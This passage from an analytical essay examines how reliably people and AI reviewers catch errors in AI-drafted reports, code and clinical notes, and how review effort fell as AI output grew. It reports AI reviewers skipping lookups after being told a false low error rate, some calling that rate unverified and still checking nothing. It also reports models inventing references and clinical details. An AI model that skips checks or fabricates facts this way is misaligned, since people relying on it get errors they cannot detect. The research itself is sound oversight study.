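| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but nearly all of the bend comes from the first lookup. After that, each lookup added about 8 or 9 percentage points, through the ninth. A systematic search with a good first guess would produce the same pattern, and the reviewer's first guess hit the faulty line 32% of the time, against 15% for a line chosen at random. With only 25 drafts per row, the mismatch at three lookups could also be chance. The results support diminishing returns, but they give little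 reason to prefer the exponential law to other curves that bend.

Some planted errors were also easier to spot than others. When Lijo had replaced a figure with another company's, the same number appeared twice in the draft. Reviewers with at least one lookup caught 89% of these errors, compared with between 44% and 67% for the other kinds. So even this small task mixed several curves, as the chip inspection did.

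In the second part, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate and specified that a lookup takes 3 minutes and an escaped error wastes 10 hours. With those figures, checking all nine lines saves time on average if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model predicts. But the average was a poor description of individual reviews, because the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of them. At a stated error rate of 2%, it made none in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

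This doesn't fit the optimal-checking formula, which predicts a gradual increase. Partial checking would also have been slightly better at some error rates. At 2%, a single lookup would have saved just under a minute per draft compared with no checking, and at 5%, about four minutes compared with a full check. The reviewers seem to have compared only full checking with no checking.

In the third part, the drafter's true error rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no errors escaped. When Lijo stated a rate of 3% for the same 40 drafts, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. At the stated time values, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

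The additional escapes occurred entirely because reviewers checked less. Across all versions of this test, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it, and missed it in the 16 cases where they didn't. A warning to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

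### From AI reviewers to people

The over-trust result is a limited test because the AI reviewer had the prices in its instructions, and at a stated rate of 3%, those prices made not checking the better choice. The reviewer did the arithmetic and acted on it. The result is relevant to companies that run AI reviewers this way, but a person has no such price list and may not do any arithmetic.

People seem to use simple rules, though. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people did an inspection task that required both search and decision. They adjusted their judgements to the probabilities and costs, but often simplified the task, for example by always stopping after one scan. If people who check AI drafts do the same, their checking time won't follow the logarithm of the error rate, even if detection follows the exponential law exactly.

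The experiment also couldn't have found a low ceiling, because every figure had a source the reviewer could look up, and nine lookups were enough to verify the whole brief. The errors were planted, and natural ones may be harder to find. Lijo had hoped to compare the two, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. The experiment doesn't cover detection when errors are rare either, because the part with truthful error rates had no faulty drafts at 2% and only one at 5%.

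A low ceiling would change the model's most surprising result. If A is below 1, the share of drafts with an escaped error is q(1 − A) + κ/(c − R), as long as checking is still worthwhile. With A = 0.6 and the other values unchanged, at an error rate of 10% the checker should stop after 9.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 4.8% of drafts go out with an error. At an error rate of 2%, 1.6% do. A better AI system would then reduce escaped errors as well as checking time, because it would make fewer of the errors that checking never finds.

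### Other detection curves

There are good reasons to doubt that human search follows the exponential law. *A variable-memory model of visual search* reports that random and systematic search both reproduce the overall pattern of search times well, but neither fully matches how people move their eyes. The paper proposes that people fall between the two because they try to search systematically but partly forget where they have looked. De Guenin also questioned the exponential assumption in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), calling it fairly realistic for many military uses but seeing definite drawbacks in others.

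Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also assume that checking AI output has diminishing returns, and they name the exponential as a common choice of curve. They justify the assumption by search theory and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The assumption therefore seems natural to other researchers, but the paper reports no measurements of people checking AI output.

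Lijo tried two other curves, one in which the chance of finding an error in the next minute rises as checking goes on and one in which it falls. The logarithmic rule for checking time failed for both, and the share of drafts with an escaped error no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Over-trust still made the work both faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it never made the work slower or cleaner.

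The escape rate also changes with the AI's error rate if the checker stops at the first error instead of setting the checking time in advance. With the numbers from the earlier example, the escape rate is 0.84% when the AI's error rate is 2% and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is more accurate.

Start-up time has a much larger effect. Suppose a checker needs four minutes to understand a draft before the search can begin, with κ, R and c as before. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above about 2.4%. The best checking time is 9.2 minutes just above that rate and zero just below it. If the AI system improves slightly and its error rate falls below this threshold, the share of drafts with an escaped error jumps from 0.85% to 2.4%, even though the checker has chosen the best time in both cases. Start-up time can therefore make all-or-nothing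 checking sensible. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their model, where a tiny difference in checking ability can move a worker from doing a task by hand to leaving it to the AI, with or without checking.

### A stopping rule that works for any curve

The logarithmic rule and the constant escape rate both need the exponential law, but the basic calculation does not. de Guenin extended Koopman's method to detection curves of any form. For a single draft and a smooth curve, the best stopping point satisfies

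q(c − R)D′(t) = 1

where D′(t) is the slope of the curve, the increase in detection probability per extra minute. If the curve has a flat start or several steps, more than one point may satisfy this equation. The checker then has to compare the total cost at each of them, and at zero minutes too.

A team could use this rule without assuming any particular law of search. It would need its own estimates of q, c and R, and a curve from people who checked the same kind of AI draft, containing a known number of errors, for set lengths of time. Lijo collected no data on people, so the values of κ in these examples are only illustrations and shouldn't be used to set quotas.

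## The case that more time does not find plausible errors

A team that measures detection against checking time on its own AI drafts could find that the curve is nearly flat. An inspector who keeps looking at a metal part will probably find a scratch, because it differs from the surface around it. But a revenue figure from the wrong year looks like every other figure in a report, and someone who has only the report can read that line ten times without learning that it is wrong. Such an error is data-limited, meaning that the reader lacks the information needed to detect it. If many AI errors are like this, detection levels off well below 100%, however slowly people check.

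This argument is reconstructed from several works. The checker may lack the source of a figure, the expertise to see that a conclusion is unlikely, or knowledge of an unwritten requirement. AI systems may also make plausible errors more often than people do, because they write fluently whether or not they are right. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references that are correctly formatted, suit their context and look almost exactly like real ones until somebody looks them up.

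*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on the use of AI in research, argues that the time needed to evaluate an output depends on its novelty, the available evidence and the researcher's expertise, and can't be inferred from its length. A short answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate. If this is right, a limit on pages or lines per hour is the wrong sort of rule. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in software competitions described lack of expertise and lack of time as separate problems. They couldn't reliably judge AI output in fields they didn't fully understand, and when they were short of time, they accepted larger pieces of work with less scrutiny.

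Both limits clearly exist. The dispute is over how common each one is, and whether errors that look data-limited really are.

### Silent defects in AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues tested plausible errors directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, each did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a visible defect in two, where the supplied checks failed and a comment explained why. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants worked at their own pace and could reread the requirements, edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

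Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Defects resolved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class schedule | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
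| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Class tags | Separated tags that differed only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

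The scheduling defect was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Testing with two classes, one starting exactly when the other ends, would have exposed it.

The task brief gave all the requirements and the code was open to read, so these defects weren't data-limited in the way that an invented quotation is. Many participants seem not to have known what to test, and knowing this depended partly on skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

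Participants also improved after the first round of three tasks, when they saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They checked beyond the compulsory test in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they tested a risk connected with the requirements rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They seem to have improved mostly by choosing better things to check, although practice probably helped and they may also have checked for longer.

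A visible failure helped participants resolve later silent defects only briefly, if at all. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, it counts against a purely data-limited explanation, because the visible failure gave participants no information about the next defect. It only gave them a reason to look harder, which apparently faded after one correct task.

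### Does longer checking cause detection?

The average times of 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for unresolved ones don't show whether searching longer helps people find defects, because the first includes repair time. If everyone searched for 5.8 minutes, and those who found the defect then spent five minutes fixing and retesting the code, the averages would still be 10.8 and 5.8 minutes even if searching longer had no effect.

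Dissanayake and colleagues also estimated an odds ratio of 5.32 for task duration, with a 95% credible interval from 2.50 to 11.35. Across the whole experiment, participants resolved 28 defects and left 43 unresolved, so the odds of success were 0.65. Multiplying those odds by 5.32 would raise the success rate from 39% to 78%. The estimate adjusts for the round, the task's place in the session and repeated observations of the same person, which makes it less likely that the link between time and success exists only because slower people are more careful or later tasks go better. It doesn't separate searching from repairing, because the recorded duration includes both. The paper doesn't report what increase in duration the ratio refers to, so the figure can't be converted into a benefit per minute.

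Comparing the tasks gives another reason for caution. If time and success were related in the same way in every task, the averages of 10.8 minutes for successes and 5.8 for failures would predict about 6 minutes for the scheduling task, where one person in twelve succeeded, and nearly 10 for billing, where nine in twelve did. Scheduling actually took longer than billing. The tasks differed in other ways, but people could clearly spend a long time on a defect without finding it.

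The difference in time was smaller in an experiment without repairs. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Older GPT models had written both the correct and the incorrect assertions, so the errors were natural. Participants took 27% longer on average when they recognized an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). In the coding-agent experiment, the difference was 86%. Repair may explain much of that larger gap, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

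Even the remaining 26 seconds may not have been spent searching for errors. Kaufman and Murali also had ten developers think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, the developers worked through a counterexample, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Suspecting an error can make people take longer, and taking longer can also lead them to suspect an error.

The programmers recognized only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, even though everything they needed was on the screen. One assertion was supposed to check whether a list contained two numbers close together, but it ignored pairs of equal numbers. Only 18% of participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong. Adding an accurate comment to an assertion raised the average response time from 94 to 114 seconds without significantly improving accuracy. The researchers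 balanced the kinds of comment within and across participants, so this is a reasonably fair test of the comments, but participants probably spent some of the extra time reading them.

Other studies of AI output don't settle the question of time either. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged whether content was true 74% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67% of the time when they were faster. But they chose their own pace, and the researchers call this result exploratory. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI answers to reasoning questions, but longer answers also took longer to read, and the paper suggests time limits for future work. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people different amounts of time to check AI output at realistic error rates.

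### Clinicians who know what the note should say

Clinicians often check notes about events they witnessed or can look up, so errors in those notes should mostly be resource-limited. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match those in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which covered 217 notes dictated in 2016. The software in that study turned a doctor's words into text, which is a different task from summarizing a conversation with a language model.

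Professional transcriptionists reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%, and the doctors who signed the notes reduced it to 7.8%. The number of significant errors fell from 468 to 41, then to 21. Most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who normally have the recording and can check the text against it. Doctors removed about half of the significant errors that remained. They had dictated the notes themselves, but the median delay before signing was almost a day, so their memories may have faded.

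Speech recognition also makes errors that are easy to spot, such as "cereal" for "serial", but others leave no sign in the text. In one note the software inserted a "no", so the note reported no blockage when the doctor had described one. The study shows how effective checking against a recording can be, but it provides little evidence about how often people catch a language model's mistakes.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases from the records, took an hour's break, and then edited a language model's drafts for the same cases. An audit found one fabricated detail in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. They took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note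 from a draft. So it's possible to catch a plausible fabrication quickly when the facts are at hand, but this is a single error, and the physicians had written up the same patient shortly before.

Their editing didn't make the notes more accurate overall. Independent physicians who didn't know which version they were reading scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited ones, 4.45 against 4.38 out of 5. The physicians agreed with each other only modestly, so the difference may not mean much. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which editing did help. The researchers randomly assigned 21 doctors to edit AI drafts or write documents from scratch, but four withdrew before starting, leaving 17. Both groups could consult simulated patient records.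 The unedited drafts received the lowest quality ratings, and edited drafts beat documents written from scratch in most respects. The groups didn't differ significantly in the time they took. The trial rated overall quality and didn't count the errors doctors caught.

Doctors can also compare a draft with their memory of the visit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), doctors in a pilot programme rated 356 AI notes about their own appointments, typically about four hours later. They reported invented information in 11.5% of them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests or procedures. A reader who had never met the patient would struggle to spot many of these mistakes. Neither study measures a detection rate, because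 doctors can only report or correct the errors they notice.

### Omissions

An omission leaves nothing wrong on the page for a reviewer to spot. O'Kane and colleagues point out that the reader has to recognize what is absent. Omissions also seem to be common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions. These are error rates in the drafts and don't measure how many omissions a reviewer would catch.

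Omissions are much easier to find when the checker has something to compare the text with. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, transcriptionists could listen to the recording, and they corrected missing words about as well as extra ones. Their edits to the software's version reduced the number of dropped words or phrases by 94% and the number of added ones by 96%. By the time doctors signed the notes, the remaining omissions had fallen by only 24% and the remaining additions by 18%. One doctor had prescribed oxycodone "as needed" for pain, but the software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

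A checker can also compare one part of a document with another. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 radiologists proofread 100 reports with 64 planted errors. In a typical omission, the report described an abnormality but left it out of the conclusion. The four residents found 44% of the omissions and 45% of all errors, while the four senior radiologists found 75% and 81%. (These totals come from the detailed results, as the abstract gives a lower omission figure for one resident.) Omissions weren't unusually hard to find here, presumably because a careful reader could see the mismatch. The original reports weren't AI-written, but the same comparison should work on an AI report that contains both a description and a conclusion.

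In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, 75% of the programmers who saw one particular assertion recognized that it was wrong. The assertion left out a condition that was in the function's description, and the programmers could compare the two clause by clause.

It's sometimes unclear whether an omission is an error. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of the 50 AI drafts. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 left out the same item. The physicians may have missed it or judged it unimportant. Taylor and colleagues defined an omission as anything missing from the note that the doctor would have included. Doctors reported omissions in 18% of the notes, more often than any other problem.

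### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the material people could use to check answers, rather than how long they checked. Its 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing an AI system's answer. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants didn't know that half of the system's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

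| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 86 seconds |

Without explanations or sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Explanations made them more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone led them to reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones.

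The small average benefit of sources may reflect how rarely participants used them. They opened a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. If unopened sources had no effect, the 10-point improvement would require a gain of about 36 points when participants opened one. This estimate is rough, because several participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. But it suggests that access to sources can raise detection considerably when people use them.

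People also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers with sources than on wrong answers shown alone. They probably spent some of that time resolving a conflict between the source and the answer. The time was useful because the source contained new information, whereas an explanation gives a checker more of the AI system's own account to read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

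An explanation can still help people catch an error if it contains a contradiction. One wrong answer in the *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* experiment was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were more accurate when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation like this one than with a consistent one. Checking the arithmetic takes time but no outside information.

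In an earlier part of the research, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only 8. Checking sources was more useful. Across both attempts, participants gave 11 correct answers after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked a source in 7 of those cases. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

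### Which errors more time can find

Whether more time helps depends on what the checker does with it. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 60% and a mean search time of five minutes, ten minutes of reading finds 52% of the errors and twenty minutes finds 59%. Suppose the other 40% are wrong figures that the checker could find by opening the sources, with the same mean search time. Spending the second ten minutes on the sources instead would raise the total to 86%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a checker who only rereads could wrongly conclude that more time doesn't help.

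| Error | Would rereading find it? | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A draft that contradicts itself | Often | Time to compare its parts |
| An invented reference | Rarely | A search of a bibliographic database |
| A wrong figure or misreported fact | Rarely, unless the checker already knows the fact | The original source, record or recording |
| A missing fact | Only if the text hints at it or the checker expects it | The source, or a list of what the text should include |
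| Code that fails in an unusual case | Sometimes, depending on skill | A test based on the requirements |

A checker with access to evidence can find a data-limited error by spending more time. Some lookups are simple enough to automate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used three bibliographic databases to verify more than 40,000 citations produced by AI models. But a database can only confirm that a reference exists, so somebody still has to read the work to see whether it supports the claim, which may take longer than reading the AI draft.

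Tests expose a defect only if they cover the case that triggers it. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect. Another ran the available tests, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't necessarily solve this, because the agent may overlook the same case it overlooked in the code.

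The argument for a low ceiling is therefore strongest when a checker has only the AI's text and no way to look anything up. It is weaker for code and for documents that come with their sources, because much of the necessary information is available and people often fail to use it. Even then, a person may never find some errors, however long they look, because they would never think of the right test. Eleven of the twelve people who worked on the scheduling task failed to resolve its defect, but they all chose when to stop, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded with another ten minutes.

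## The case that how much people choose to check matters more than how fast they can

People who check AI output at work usually decide for themselves when to stop, as the participants in the scheduling task did. A laboratory curve starts from a fixed number of minutes per item. At work, that number depends on how busy the checker is, how much they trust the producer and how finished the output looks, and for many items it is zero. If so, even a perfectly measured curve predicts little about how many errors checkers miss without a measure of how much people check. This view is reconstructed from studies of a workplace, public software projects and experiments on trust.

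Average checking time isn't enough to predict how many errors a reviewer will find. With a mean search time of five minutes and a ceiling of 100%, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every document finds 86% of the errors, while one who spends twenty minutes on half the documents and skips the rest has the same average but finds only 49%.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose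 1.5-fold, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of written review per reviewer held fairly steady, even as the share of pull requests that received it fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, if the percentages start from the same period, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a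 comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers seem to have kept doing about the same amount of written review and let the rest through. Merge times are consistent with this. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass this kind of review, not by reviewing each pull request faster.

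Suppose a commented review catches as many errors as before and an approval without a comment catches none. The fall from 39% to 21% would then cut the share of errors that people find by almost half. For speed alone to cause the same drop, reviewers in the ten-minute example would have to cut their time to about three minutes.

That calculation probably understates reviewers' effort, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. AI reviewers may also have raised the points that people used to raise. Towards the end of the period, the company began approving some pull requests automatically. Some of the change was therefore due to company policy, and "chosen effort" has to include managers' choices as well as reviewers'.

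### The revert rate did not rise

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. If less human review had let many more defects through, that share should have risen.

He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request in the same repository than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, which suggests that these developers were simply busier.

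Reviewers also did not neglect AI-labelled work in particular. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. He and colleagues read this as a sign of greater engagement, but the extra 20% is elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was looking at the code.

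These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Human review may not have been catching many of the defects that lead to reverts, or automated review may have caught them instead. In either case, the fall in human effort would have mattered less than people who hold this view suppose.

But reverts are a weak measure of escaped errors. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes have a defect and review catches 4 of them. If developers later revert 20% of the 6 that escape, there are 1.2 reverts per 100 changes. If review catches only 2 and developers revert 15% of the 8 that escape, there are still 1.2 reverts, although a third more defects escaped. The share that developers revert could easily fall if fewer people know the code, or if later changes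 soon depend on the defective one.

Reverts did grow, but more slowly than pull requests. He et al. estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's reverts by 1.4 and their total pull requests by 1.8. They also point out that reverts and quick fixes miss defects that surface slowly, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

A revert rate can miss wasteful code, which still works and so gives developers little reason to undo it. At another large company, developers reverted AI-generated code less often than human-written code, according to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026). But the AI-generated code's use of computing power grew more, to about 1.31 times the baseline by early 2026, compared with 1.25 times for human-written code. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), a report on the same study of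 3.52 million changes, adds that memory use grew about 8% more in functions with a lot of AI code.

Reviewers at that company did check AI code. They opened 1.92 times as many threads that the author had to resolve before submitting the change, and wrote 1.39 times as many comments. As with the defects logged at Cisco, these counts could be higher because reviewers looked harder, because there was more to find, or both.

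### Human review in public software projects

Evidence from public repositories seems contradictory at first. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations lasted an average of 1.76 rounds when people reviewed human-written code and 11.8% longer, or about two rounds, when they reviewed AI-generated code.

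Some of that extra length had little to do with scrutiny. Two-thirds of the conversations about AI code continued after the reviewer's first round because an AI agent replied. In one of these, which ran to 16 turns, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

Many AI changes get no such conversation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken part in only 16%. This is compatible with the longer conversations that Zhong and colleagues found, because they included only changes that somebody had commented on.

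The 61% figure also overstates how much code nobody looked at, because Duma and colleagues had to count an approval without a comment as no review. By that standard, human review at the company with the doubling target would have fallen from 39% to 21%. People approved half of its pull requests without a comment, and those would have counted as unreviewed by humans all along.

In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The lower overall figure for AI code therefore seems to depend largely on which projects receive it. About 26% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones, so counting comments overstates how much people discussed faults in the code.

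### Load seems to matter more than the AI label

In both the company and the shared repositories, people were about as likely to review AI-written code as human-written code. If trust in AI made people check less, they should have reviewed the AI-written code less often. The decline at the company looks more like the effect of too much work for the available reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

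By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. Some of that other code was probably AI-assisted too, because the researchers could detect only AI use that left a trace. Meanwhile, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The comment and code figures cover somewhat different sets of contributors, but they suggest that reviewers have a fairly fixed amount of attention to spread over more code.

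The decline was greatest where volume was highest. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from these accounts and commented on specific lines in 3% to 7%.

Developers also report being wary of AI-authored code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. It found that 65% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, and about 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

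A questionnaire can't show how much its respondents check when they're busy. Someone who distrusts AI output and wants more evidence may still approve the twentieth change of the day after a glance. Persuading reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore not help much if they have no time to check.

### An experiment with a wrong grade

Even when people have little to check, their beliefs about the source can still matter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list that marked every answer right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair grade 8, and the others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system,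 and asked them for their own grade.

When the suggested grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of about half a point in either direction.

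The label clearly affected how teachers handled an unfairly low grade, but it explains only a small part of their errors. A teacher who kept the suggested grade would have been 3 points off, and even those who thought a colleague had set it corrected only about half of that error on average.

It's less clear that the teachers over-trusted AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the grader was, but they asked about this after the teachers had graded. On average, teachers rated the AI grader below the human one, whether the grade was too high or too low, though people can defer to a system they say they don't think much of.

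The experiment didn't record whether teachers worked out the fair grade. Some may have made too little effort and only skimmed the list. Others may have seen that four answers were right and still raised the grade only part of the way from 5 to 8. More checking time wouldn't help them, because they had trouble overruling the suggestion. The AI reviewers in Lijo's test, by contrast, missed errors only when they didn't look.

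Experiments on code give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an experiment by Tang and others with 28 people, telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking. The grading result therefore doesn't show that an AI label makes people careless in general.

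### Output that looks finished

People may check a document less when it looks polished, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude model from one week in January. An AI classifier recorded whether users did things such as clarify their goal or check a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

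| What the user did | Difference when there was an artifact |
| --- | --- |
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who were making something put more work into directing the model and less into questioning what it produced. This is more surprising because, across all conversations, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as those who didn't.

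Even so, the comparison can't show that polish causes people to check less. Anthropic suggests that users may treat finished-looking work as finished, but also that factual accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing a screen layout. Users may also have checked the work by running the code or opening a cited source. Those checks wouldn't appear in the conversation, though both are better than asking the model to explain itself.

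Some people also skip checking because they expect nobody to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers whose main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors. Similarly, in an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

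### When effort matters and when the ceiling does

How much people choose to check can explain why a faulty change gets through when nobody looks at it, but not why people miss errors while looking. The programmers in the experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali nearly always looked, and still missed more than half of the errors.

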